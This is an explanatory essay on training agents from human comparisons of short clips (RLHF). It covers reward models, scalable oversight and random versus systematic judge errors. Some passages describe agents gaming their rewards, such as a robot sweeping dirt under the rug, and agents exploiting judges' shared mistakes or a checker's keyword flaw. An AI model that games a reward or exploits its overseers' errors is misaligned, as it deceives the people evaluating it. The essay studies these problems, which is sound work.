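# Training AI agents on human comparisons of short clips: how far such judgements can replace expert evaluation

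## What clip comparison is and the argument for relying on it

Clip comparison is a method of training an AI agent without writing down its goal as a formula. A person watches two short videos of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. After several hundred or several thousand such choices, a program can estimate what the person wants, and the agent practises until it does well by that estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method works with modern neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. The wider family of methods is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and later became a common step in training chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

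Most of the judges in the 2017 experiments were contractors who did not know the tasks beforehand, and they took three to five seconds per choice on average. It is still unclear how far such quick judgements can replace those of someone who knows the task and has time to check the work.

### Goals that are hard to write down

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment. At each step it receives an observation, such as a screen image or the angles of a robot's joints, and responds with an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. Ordinarily the environment also returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In an Atari game the score can serve as the reward, so specifying the agent's goal takes little thought.

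Most tasks have no score. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is not clear how anyone would construct a reward from the robot's sensor readings. If the designer uses a rough approximation, the agent will satisfy the approximation even where it differs from the intended task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary office robot. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can shut its eyes. The amount of cleaning supplies used might ordinarily track the amount of cleaning done, but a robot rewarded for using them can pour bleach down the drain. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but then has to think of other possible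 damage, such as to the electrical sockets and the walls.

Even when a goal can be written as a formula, writing it can take a while. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI post that announced the work on clip comparison, reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated hopping robot do a backflip. Their formula multiplies backward roll by a weighted sum of height, joint motion and backward slide, and they had to choose the weights, such as 0.3 and 0.05. The robot did flip, but by their account much less elegantly than the one that learned from comparisons.

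There are two obvious ways to avoid writing a reward formula. One is to have the agent imitate a demonstration, which fails where people cannot give one, for instance with a robot that has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. The other is to have a person score everything the agent does, which takes too much of that person's time because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Even for the backflip, a fairly small task, the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, while the human evaluator spent less than an hour comparing clips.

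### Scalable oversight

Amodei and colleagues called this difficulty scalable oversight. They suggested that the real objective for a cleaning robot is how happy the user would be after spending "a few hours looking at the result in detail". Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether the user looks pleased on entering the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These checks do not perfectly track what the user cares about. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug would pass the check for visible dirt but do badly on a detailed inspection.

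"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed combining a few time-consuming evaluations with many quick ones, and giving the agent some way to learn when the quick ones are valid. One version it listed is to train a model to predict the reward from the few episodes that somebody has evaluated, and to use its predictions for the rest. Clip comparison, introduced a year later in a paper that shares two of the same authors, is close to this version, but its reward model learns from quick glances at pairs of clips instead of inspections that take a few hours.

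The term "scalable oversight" has since widened. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills the task requires. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. In the 2016 version, the overseer could judge correctly given enough time, but full evaluation would take too long. The term now also covers tasks that the overseer lacks the ability to evaluate, where more time may not help.

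### The training loop

The method of Christiano and colleagues consists of three processes that run side by side.

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces long records of observations and actions, called trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible, with the difference that the reward comes from a neural network, the reward model, and the agent never sees the task's true score.
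2. A program cuts pairs of short segments out of these trajectories and shows them to the judge as video clips, one to two seconds long. The judge marks the left clip or the right clip as better, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The program fits the reward model to the answers so far, so that clips the judge preferred receive higher predicted reward. The updated reward model then supplies the rewards for the first process.

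The judges read only one or two sentences about each task. Under the written guide, they were to select the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in the clip. Before judging clips from an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. The guide was more exact for the hopping robot, where judges were to consider first whether the robot's centre moved to the right and to use its height to break a tie.

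The first comparisons (500 in the Atari runs) are between clips of random movement, because the policy is still untrained. Comparisons become less frequent as training goes on, but they continue because an improving agent keeps reaching situations that earlier comparisons did not cover. To choose which pairs to show the judges, the researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the judgements and selected the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

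The researchers also tried to ensure that the agent could learn what the task was only from the judges. They covered the score display in the Atari games. They also removed the signal that an episode has ended, because a simulated robot whose episode stops when it falls over can learn from this alone that falling is bad.

### From answers to rewards

The reward model has to turn answers of the form "left is better" into a number for every step the agent takes. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward it predicts when the agent sees observation $o_t$ and takes action $a_t$, and add these predictions up over each clip:

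$$R_1 = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1), \qquad R_2 = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2).$$

The predicted chance that the judge prefers the first clip is then

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It is closely related to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Here, the difference between two summed rewards gives the chance that a person prefers one clip to the other.

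Fitting means choosing the reward model that makes the judges' actual answers least surprising. The measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss, added up over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)\right].$$

If the judge chose the first clip, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. If the judge called a tie, both are 0.5. The program discards comparisons the judge marked "can't tell".

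Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The formula gives a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73.1%, that the judge prefers the first clip. The loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$ if the judge prefers the first clip and 1.313 if the judge prefers the second. In the second case, fitting adjusts the network more, so that the two sums better match the judge's answer.

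Christiano and colleagues made one adjustment that matters for what follows. The plain formula implies that a judge almost never errs when one clip is far better than the other, whereas real people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the choice. So they assumed that 10% of answers are random, with even odds for each clip. The 73.1% becomes 0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 70.8%. The change is small here and large where the reward model is very sure of itself:

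| Difference between the summed rewards | Chance that the higher clip wins | The same, with 10% random answers | Loss if the judge picks the lower clip | The same, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% | 3.049 | 2.379 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% | 10.000 | 2.995 |

The adjustment keeps the loss from any single answer below 3. Without it, one misclick on an obvious pair could count as much as dozens of sound answers.

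Adding the same amount to every step's reward does not change the formula's predictions for clips of equal length. The judges' answers therefore cannot fix an absolute level of reward, so the researchers rescaled the rewards to a standard range. The formula also treats a clip's worth as the sum of the rewards earned inside it, called its partial return. A judge gives one answer about a clip of, say, 25 steps, without indicating which step earned it. The reward model has to infer this from many clips that combine good and bad steps in different ways.

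### From clips to whole responses

Developers later used the same kind of comparison to train language models, with little change to the mathematics. A whole response replaces the clip. A labeller reads a prompt with two or more candidate responses and ranks them; ranking four responses yields six pairs. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs one number, and the numbers for two responses replace $R_1$ and $R_2$. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses that score well, normally with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with. The penalty helps keep the chatbot from repeating a few stock replies.

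A labeller who reads a whole response has an advantage over the contractor who watches a second and a half of video, because the contractor does not see what happens before or after the clip. However, the response may contain a proof or program that the labeller cannot verify by reading alone.

Developers no longer need a learned reward model for some of this work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on programmatic checks, which compare a final answer with an answer key or run generated code against tests. Tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended writing, still need a person or a model to judge the output.

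### Expert evaluation, and two kinds of error

Expert evaluation is assessment by someone competent in the task who has the time and information to check the whole performance. The few hours of detailed inspection described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* are an example of the time needed. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the competence with experiments on tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail, so that the specialists can provide the standard for judging everyone else. The contractor comparing two clips may lack the competence, and certainly lacks the time and most of the information.

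Experts also make mistakes, so their verdict is a standard of comparison, not a guarantee of truth. Quick judgements successfully replace it if they produce an agent that an expert, after careful examination, finds about as good as one trained on the expert's own evaluations. Not every quick judgement has to be right, but success depends heavily on the kinds of errors people make.

Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes random error from systematic error. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's vocabulary, defines random error as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. When the measurements are human judgements, random errors are mistakes that differ from one judge to the next, which combining many answers cancels out, and systematic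 errors are mistakes that judges share.

Suppose each judge independently picks the worse clip 30% of the time. A majority of three judges is then wrong 21.6% of the time, and a majority of eleven 7.8%. But if the robot has swept the dirt under the rug and every judge prefers the room that looks clean, eleven judges give the same wrong answer as one, and their agreement makes it look well founded. The UK AISI post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* argues that a procedure that consults a fallible human can average out random errors by sampling enough answers, but has to ask different questions if the human is systematically wrong. Human judges do seem prone to systematic errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can produce them in this kind of oversight.

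The 2017 method's assumption that 10% of answers are random allows for random error, as does the uncertainty built into the Bradley–Terry formula. Neither allows for mistakes that the judges share. If all the judges prefer the clip in which dirt is swept under the rug, the loss is lowest for a reward model that scores that clip higher, and the fitting process cannot distinguish the mistake from a genuine preference.

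The distinction between random and systematic errors takes on a further meaning once an agent trains on the judgements. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies automatic checkers of a model's answers. It defines an error as random if, given whether the answer is correct, the error does not depend on the question or on what the model wrote. A systematic error does depend on them, for example on whether the answer contains a certain keyword. A model can learn to exploit a systematic error by including the keyword, but it cannot learn to make random errors fall in its favour.

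Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. These studies also concern automatic checkers and largely leave out human preference models. One model they cite scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. Models can tolerate only a limited amount of random error, however, since another model in the same study collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. People may tolerate or produce errors at quite different rates from automatic checkers, but the logic of the definition does not depend on who judges.

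### The argument in six premises

Christiano and colleagues wanted their method to handle tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, to let non-experts teach the agent, to scale to large problems, and to take little of people's time. The resulting judgements can replace expert evaluation only if six things are true.

1. People can recognise good behaviour when they see it, even behaviour they could not produce.
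2. The clip contains what matters for telling good behaviour from bad.
3. The view that the judge gets of the clip shows what matters in it.
4. The judge understands what the view shows.
5. Training does not lead the agent to exploit the judge's errors.
6. A number of judgements small enough to collect is enough to train the agent.

A judge who knows a clean office on sight can still misjudge a clip of the office robot. The clip may show neat desk-wiping but begin just after the robot threw away somebody's phone. Or the robot may throw the phone away during the clip, but behind a desk that blocks the camera. Or the judge may clearly see the robot wipe a varnished table with a solvent but not know that the solvent will ruin it.

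In all three cases, other judges who saw the same clip from the same camera and lacked the same knowledge would make the same mistake. These errors are systematic, and the agent can exploit them. Collecting more judgements of the same kind helps when a judge was simply tired, but it does not remove these errors. A longer clip, a second camera or a judge who knows about varnish might remove them, but each makes a judgement slower or more expensive to obtain, so repairing one premise can put the last one at risk.

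## Whether people can recognise good behaviour they could not produce

The first premise requires only that people can tell a robot's good backflip from a bad one on sight. This premise matters most where people can neither make the robot perform a backflip nor write a formula that scores one.

People can judge the hopping robot's backflip, but hardly anyone could demonstrate it by hand, because controlling the one-legged robot means choosing a force for each of three joints many times a second. OpenAI described the task as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". About 900 comparisons taught the robot to flip, land upright and repeat. They took the evaluator under an hour, while writing a reward formula took two hours. Each answer carries about one bit of information, so all of them together would fit into a text message.

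Christiano and colleagues taught two other new behaviours in this way. Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, a racing game in which players normally overtake other cars, the agent learned to drive alongside them after roughly 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background confused it. These behaviours have no official score, so the evidence that the training worked is that people recognise them in the videos. This is a weak test because it relies on the ability it is supposed to check. Tasks with a score provide better evidence, since researchers can hide the score from the agent and then use it to measure what the agent learned.

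### Why evaluating might be easier than producing

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly make the more general assumption that, for many tasks people want done, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" could mean that evaluation takes less labour or fewer insights, or something closer to the computer science idea that checking a solution takes fewer steps than finding one.

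Part of the argument concerns credit assignment, the problem of working out which past actions caused a result, such as which moves won a game of Go. A teacher who demonstrates a task, or who rates each action by how much it helps, must already have solved this problem, and an agent that follows such a teacher does not usually become much better than the teacher. Someone who only judges outcomes can leave the problem to the reinforcement learning algorithm, which tries many actions and learns which lead to outcomes the judge likes. If people can recognise good behaviour they could not produce, they can train agents to do things they cannot do themselves.

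The paper also gives a counterexample. When the outcome is just a yes or no, evaluating it may be as hard as producing it. To check the answer to "Will this bridge hold a 40-tonne lorry?", for example, an engineer has to do the calculation. Leike and colleagues reply that the assumption holds if the user also wants an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. That seems right for an engineer who can go through the calculation line by line. An explanation helps less if the judge cannot follow the calculation, and a video of a robot comes with no explanation. The assumption is also about outcomes, and a clip of a second and a half may end before the outcome is clear.

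### The 2017 results

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. For each task they trained one agent on labels from human contractors and others on synthetic labels from a program that always picks the clip with the higher true score. They also trained agents in the usual way, on the true score. The contractors and the program judged clips of the same length, so a performance gap between the agents trained on their labels mostly reflects people's mistakes in judging clips rather than information missing from the clips.

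For the robots, the researchers collected 700 human labels per task and compared them with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels. With 700 labels, the agents performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient.

The Atari games were harder and took 5,500 human labels each. On most of them, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels. The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the gap: labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run, and the contractors' uneven pace, which could bunch the labels in a narrow part of the game. The uneven pace has nothing to do with whether people recognise good play. The worst result was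 on Q*bert, where the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

Human labels did better than synthetic labels in two cases. One was Ant, a four-legged robot, where the advantage was clear. The researchers had told the judges to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which helped the agent learn. The true score also contained a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. Some of the improvement on Ant was therefore due to the researchers' instruction.

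The other was Enduro, where human labels beat ordinary reinforcement learning. A car that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so an agent that learns from the score has little to learn from. The judges tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards passing another, which gave the agent useful feedback before it could overtake. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that the agent eventually achieved superhuman results on Enduro, but that the method failed on Q\*bert and Breakout. Enduro is probably the best evidence for the premise in these experiments, because the judges did not have to drive at a superhuman level to see that one car was catching up with another.

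These results for human labels come from a single run per task, while the curves for synthetic labels and ordinary reinforcement learning average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Training on a learned reward was also less stable than training on the true one, so any one of the human results could be lucky or unlucky. The researchers had also removed the penalty for large joint forces from the robot tasks' original scores, because those forces do not show on video.

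Some of the feedback came from the authors themselves. One of them stood in for the contractors on Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, and the authors judged all the novel behaviours. Leike, Martic and Legg write that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert is sometimes enough, and give the backflip as an example of what such feedback can teach, but according to the original paper the backflip was one of the behaviours the authors judged. It is good evidence that someone who knows the task can recognise a behaviour more quickly than they can specify it, but it doesn't show that a novice could have taught the backflip.

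### What the instructions supplied

The contractors who judged the other tasks were new to them, but they had a written guide to what counted as good behaviour. For Ant, the guide stated that "the first priority is for the robot to be standing upright". For BeamRider, a shooting game, it listed hitting enemy ships as "good" and getting shot as "very bad", which showed the judges roughly how much each event should count. For Seaquest, it included the warning "Don't let your submarine run out of air", a risk that a newcomer might not recognise from a second or two of video.

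The guide for judging Reacher, a robot arm that has to keep its tip close to a target, was almost a formula. It described being near for a while and then far as "worse than being at an intermediate distance for the entire clip". Suppose one arm spends half the clip at distance 1 and half at distance 9, while another stays at distance 5. Their average distance is the same, and a judge without the guide might well call it a tie. If the penalty is the square of the distance, the first arm's average penalty is 41 and the second's is 25, so the second does better, as the guide requires.

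The guide also explained that contractors played an Atari game for five minutes before judging it because it is often "hard to tell what the game is about just by looking at short clips". So specifying a task and recognising success are less separate than the backflip example suggests. Someone who knew the task had written a specification in plain words, and the contractors applied it to hundreds or thousands of clips. This arrangement can still save a lot of expert time, but it does not show that people can recognise good behaviour without instruction.

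Later projects have often given the judges even more help. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, had experts label five examples per task and explain their reasoning, and asked crowd workers to play each Atari game for at least ten minutes. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) got its human labels for robot tasks from domain experts with specific criteria to follow, and *STAIR* (2025) used its own authors as labellers.

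### Why comparisons and not scores

A judge could also score one clip at a time. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for the robots and the novel behaviours. They report this as an observation, without figures. One plausible reason is that consistent scoring requires the judge to remember a standard, which comparing two clips does not. Early in training, when most clips show a robot flopping about, a judge might give a single clean hop seven out of ten. A thousand clips later the same hop would look poor, and the judge would have to remember the old standard to give it the same score.

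The annotators for *RoboJudge* (2026), who scored AI-generated robot videos from 1 to 5, had trouble agreeing on a scale. In their first practice round, two annotators gave the same video exactly the same score only 32.8% of the time. After four rounds, each using 100 videos and followed by feedback from reviewers, exact agreement rose to 52.9%. Agreement to within one point rose from 76.2% to 92.1%, but an expert still decided the final label.

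The second reason was more technical. Christiano and colleagues also trained reward models to predict a clip's total true reward instead of the result of a comparison. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where the researchers kept little more than the sign of each reward, neither approach was consistently better. A program supplied all the answers in this test, so it measured how easily a network learns from each kind of answer, not which kind people give more reliably.

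Comparisons can take longer than ratings. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. For Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because many of the pairs looked nearly the same. But each comparison covers two clips, so participants judged about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, found that comparisons were about six seconds faster per page than ratings and gave similar results.

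*Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) reports an experiment in which people preferred the rankings produced by their own comparisons to those from other methods. The comparisons took longer in total because participants compared every possible pair, which means 190 comparisons for 20 items. Clip comparison needs only a small sample of the possible pairs, because the reward model generalises from them. Consistency seems a better reason than speed for asking people to compare.

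### How often judges agree

If people can recognise good behaviour, different judges should usually pick the same clip. Christiano and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but some later projects do. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators compared 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two simulated settings. They were unanimous on 78.5% of the pairs in one setting and 80.0% in the other. When one annotator dissented, the other two still agreed, so any two annotators agreed about 86% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

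Agreement was more likely because the instructions named the criteria, such as smooth motion and task completion, and because in a third of the pairs one robot succeeded and the other failed.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports similar agreement for a different kind of material, records of software agents that use tools. Its measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

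$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance would produce. Two annotators who followed a rubric reached a kappa between 0.71 and 0.86. If chance agreement is 50%, this means that they chose the same record between 86% and 93% of the time.

People agree less when the criterion is vague. In *AlignDiff* (2023), annotators with detailed guidelines agreed well about straightforward attributes of a simulated robot's movement, but less well about its "humanness". The paper attributes this to the idea being abstract and to people having different standards for it.

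It is possible to turn the first of these figures into a rough error rate. Suppose that each of three judges picks the wrong video with probability $p$, independently of the others and equally often for every pair. They are unanimous if all are right or all are wrong, so

$$(1-p)^3 + p^3 = 0.785,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.08$. The true rate is higher if the judges also share some mistakes, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

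Whether 8% is low enough depends on the training method and on where the errors fall. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button, using synthetic labels with deliberate errors. An existing method that learned only from comparisons succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of the labels were reversed at random, and 2.3% of the time when 15% were. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 100% of the time. When the errors fell mostly on pairs with similar scores, another existing method succeeded 71.8% of the time. The two methods differ, so their figures are not directly comparable, but it makes sense that confusing two nearly equal clips does less damage than getting an obvious pair wrong. Apart from slips of the finger, people probably make more errors on nearly equal clips than on obvious pairs.

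Cao and colleagues' own method starts from a rough reward written in advance, such as one for moving the robot's hand closer to the object, and uses comparisons to correct it. With a reward based on distances to the object and the goal, it succeeded 98.8% of the time even though 10% of the labels were reversed. Some prior knowledge of the task can therefore make up for a good deal of random error in the judgements.

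### Recent agents trained by people who did not design them

Many experiments on clip comparison still use few human judges or none. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only synthetic labels. The paper also reports tests with crowd labels, and suggests that these may mix different people's preferences in a way that is hard for its algorithms to capture.

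For *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) recruited ten judges from outside the research team. Each judge compared 50 pairs of videos of a simulated robot arm pressing a button and 50 pairs of it opening a door, for a total of 500 comparisons per task. The judges had a short description of each task and could not call a tie. The researchers then trained ten agents per task, each on a single judge's answers, so one judge's mistakes could not cancel another's.

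The table gives average success rates for one version of Taranovic and colleagues' method and for a baseline that imitates recorded behaviour. The synthetic labels come from a highly trained agent, which they use in place of an expert judge.

| Task | Labels (50 per agent) | Imitation baseline | PAWS | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | Synthetic | 69% | 82% | 13 |
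| Button press | Human | 44.7% | 56.2% | 11.5 |
| Door opening | Synthetic | 48% | 65% | 17 |
| Door opening | Human | 73.6% | 86.0% | 12.4 |

Human labels produced slightly smaller gains over the baseline than synthetic labels did. This difference may be noise, since the margin of error on the synthetic result for the door is 15 points either way. The gains are a fairer comparison than the raw results, which are much worse with human labels for the button and much better for the door. The baseline shifts in the same directions by similar amounts, which suggests that something besides the judge changed between the experiments.

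The results are encouraging for non-expert judges, but the test was fairly easy. The videos came from four versions of an agent at different stages of training, and the best version already pressed the button 96% of the time and opened the door every time, so the judges had to pick out good behaviour that was already in the recordings. In the 2017 experiments, the agent started from random movement and the judges had to guide it through many stages of doing the task badly. Taranovic and colleagues do not report how often their judges agreed.

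Cao and colleagues' user study is closer to the 2017 procedure, because the agent kept training while people judged it. Five volunteers gave 400 answers in all, 20 at a time, as a simulated arm learned to open a window. The researchers gave them a task description and a short practice round, and asked them to avoid ties. The agent that started from a rough reward learned faster and succeeded more often than one trained on comparisons alone, which did poorly with so few answers.

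The screen also showed each clip's total true reward, as a reference for doubtful cases. This makes the study a poor test of unaided recognition, since volunteers could have picked the clip with the higher number. Yet Cao and colleagues show an example in which the higher-scoring clip looked worse, and report that most of the volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip in such comparisons. Their explanation is that a movement can earn a high reward and still look clumsy or indirect. They do not report how often this happened.

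Cao and colleagues take such cases as a reason to learn from people, because the score misses something people care about. That is a fair reading if the robot's owner wants it to move gracefully. But if the owner only wants the window open, the volunteers marked down a successful movement for looking awkward. An expert might know that the awkward approach gives the arm a better grip on the handle. Since most of the volunteers had the same preference, asking more people like them would probably reinforce it.

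## What a short clip leaves out

Most of Cao and colleagues' volunteers disliked the robot arm's awkward approach to the window handle, but that approach may give the arm a better grip. Viewers can't tell until the arm starts to pull, and a clip of a second or two may end before then. However skilled people are at recognising good behaviour, they can do so only if the clip shows what makes it good, which is the second premise.

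### How long a clip has to be

Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips for the simulated robots (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7-second clips for the Atari games (25 steps). They chose these lengths based on how long people took to judge clips. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation, so slightly longer ones took hardly any more time to judge. With longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

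The paper also reports that longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. Once judging time grows in proportion to clip length, a three-second clip takes twice as long to judge as a 1.5-second clip but is less than twice as helpful. Judges therefore do better to compare more short clips, which explains the choice of clip length. The paper gives no figures for how judging time or helpfulness changed with length.

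This rule uses the judge's time well, but it doesn't account for how far apart the important events in a task are. A robot whose mistakes show up after ten seconds would get much the same clips as one whose mistakes show up immediately.

The researchers also tried comparing single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks, with a program supplying the answers. Performance differed greatly, and they estimated that getting the same results with single frames would have taken far more comparisons. They could not run this test on Atari, where the reward model needs several consecutive frames. Clips also help in games where points are rare. Two single frames will usually both earn nothing, so the program can only call a tie, but with clips such ties never made up a large majority of the answers.

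The tasks in these experiments suited short clips. The simulated robots received reward at every step for things like speed and position, so a second and a half of running was a fair sample of the whole run.

The exception was Q\*bert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies and the edge. The agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, and the researchers suggest that the clips may have been too confusing to judge. When the program judged clips of the same length, the agent learned slowly but eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, so the points earned in 1.7 seconds were enough to learn from. But the program reads the points directly from the game, while a person has to work out from a few hops which cubes have changed and where the enemies are going. If the researchers are right, a clip can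 contain the reward but lack the context a person needs to notice it. They report no run with longer clips of Q\*bert, so this is only a guess.

### Partial return and regret

The formula that turns answers into rewards assumes that judges go by partial return. For a clip $\sigma$ of $n$ steps, this is the sum of the rewards $r_t$:

$$\Sigma_\sigma r = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t.$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people do not judge clips by partial return, the total reward collected within a clip. They give the example of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one clip, the car heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape slightly reduces the reward in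 the second, while the crash happens after the first clip ends. Most people would probably still prefer the second clip.

Knox and colleagues propose that people go by regret instead. Write $V^*(s)$ for the value of a state $s$, meaning the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from that state until the task ends. If every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_n$ is

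$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_n)\right).$$

The first term is the most the agent could have earned from the start of the clip. The bracket contains what it did earn during the clip, plus the most it can still earn afterwards. The difference is what the agent lost through its choices. It is zero if every action in the clip was the best available, and positive otherwise. The car heading for the wall has high regret even though it crashes after the clip, because the clip ends in a state with a very low value.

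For example, a robot on a grid might lose 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. If it starts five steps away, the value of its starting state is −5.

| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

Each step away from the goal has a regret of 2, because the robot wastes one step and needs another to undo it. The partial returns are equal, so the partial-return model gives a 50% chance that a judge prefers the first clip. The regret model applies the same kind of formula to the difference in regret and gives $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98.2%.

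The two models also differ on games such as chess and Go, where the reward is zero until the end. A clip from the middle of a chess game has a partial return of zero whether the player captures a queen or loses one.

### Judges look past the end of the clip

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers discarded the answers of workers who did badly on questions about the task or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

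They then measured how well each model predicted answers they had not used to fit it, using cross-entropy loss (lower is better).

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing (always 50%) | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Its improvement over guessing is about 70% larger than partial return's, but both models predict individual answers poorly. This is partly because no model can get a loss below 0.69 on a tie.

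Another test supports the idea that people look ahead. Knox and colleagues looked at pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by the same amount, so partial return could not explain why the answers varied. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more from start to end.

These judges knew what every event was worth and had driven on the same map, so they had a fair idea of where the van was heading. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less true of people with less expertise. A clip can therefore omit a consequence without much harm if the judge can foresee it. For example, a strong chess player may see from two moves that a position is lost, but a beginner needs to watch the rest of the game.

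The 2017 contractors were told to consider only events they saw in the clip, which discouraged looking ahead. They were also told not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation, such as whether it had more lives or had reached a more advanced level. If the agent was already dead when the clip started, they could treat its performance as average play. In effect, the guide's instructions were to judge by partial return, as the formula assumes people do.

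People may not have judged the clips entirely on what they showed. In Enduro, judges favoured cars that were only catching up with others, which earns nothing by itself and is good only because it can lead to overtaking. Agents trained on these judgements did better than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so looking past the end of the clip seems to have helped.

The program fits its reward model as if the judges compared partial return, but they go by something closer to regret. On the grid, a reward model fitted to such answers would give more reward for steps towards the goal than for steps away, although the true reward is −1 for both. This error is mostly useful, because the robot gets feedback at every step on whether it is going the right way.

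In the van experiment, the choice of model mattered most when there were few preferences to learn from. Knox and colleagues divided the human preferences into sets of different sizes and learned a reward function from each. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. With between 18 and 91, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The comparison included a second batch of preferences that the researchers had collected solely to improve the partial return model's results. Without that batch, the partial return model led to worse driving than choosing every move at random.

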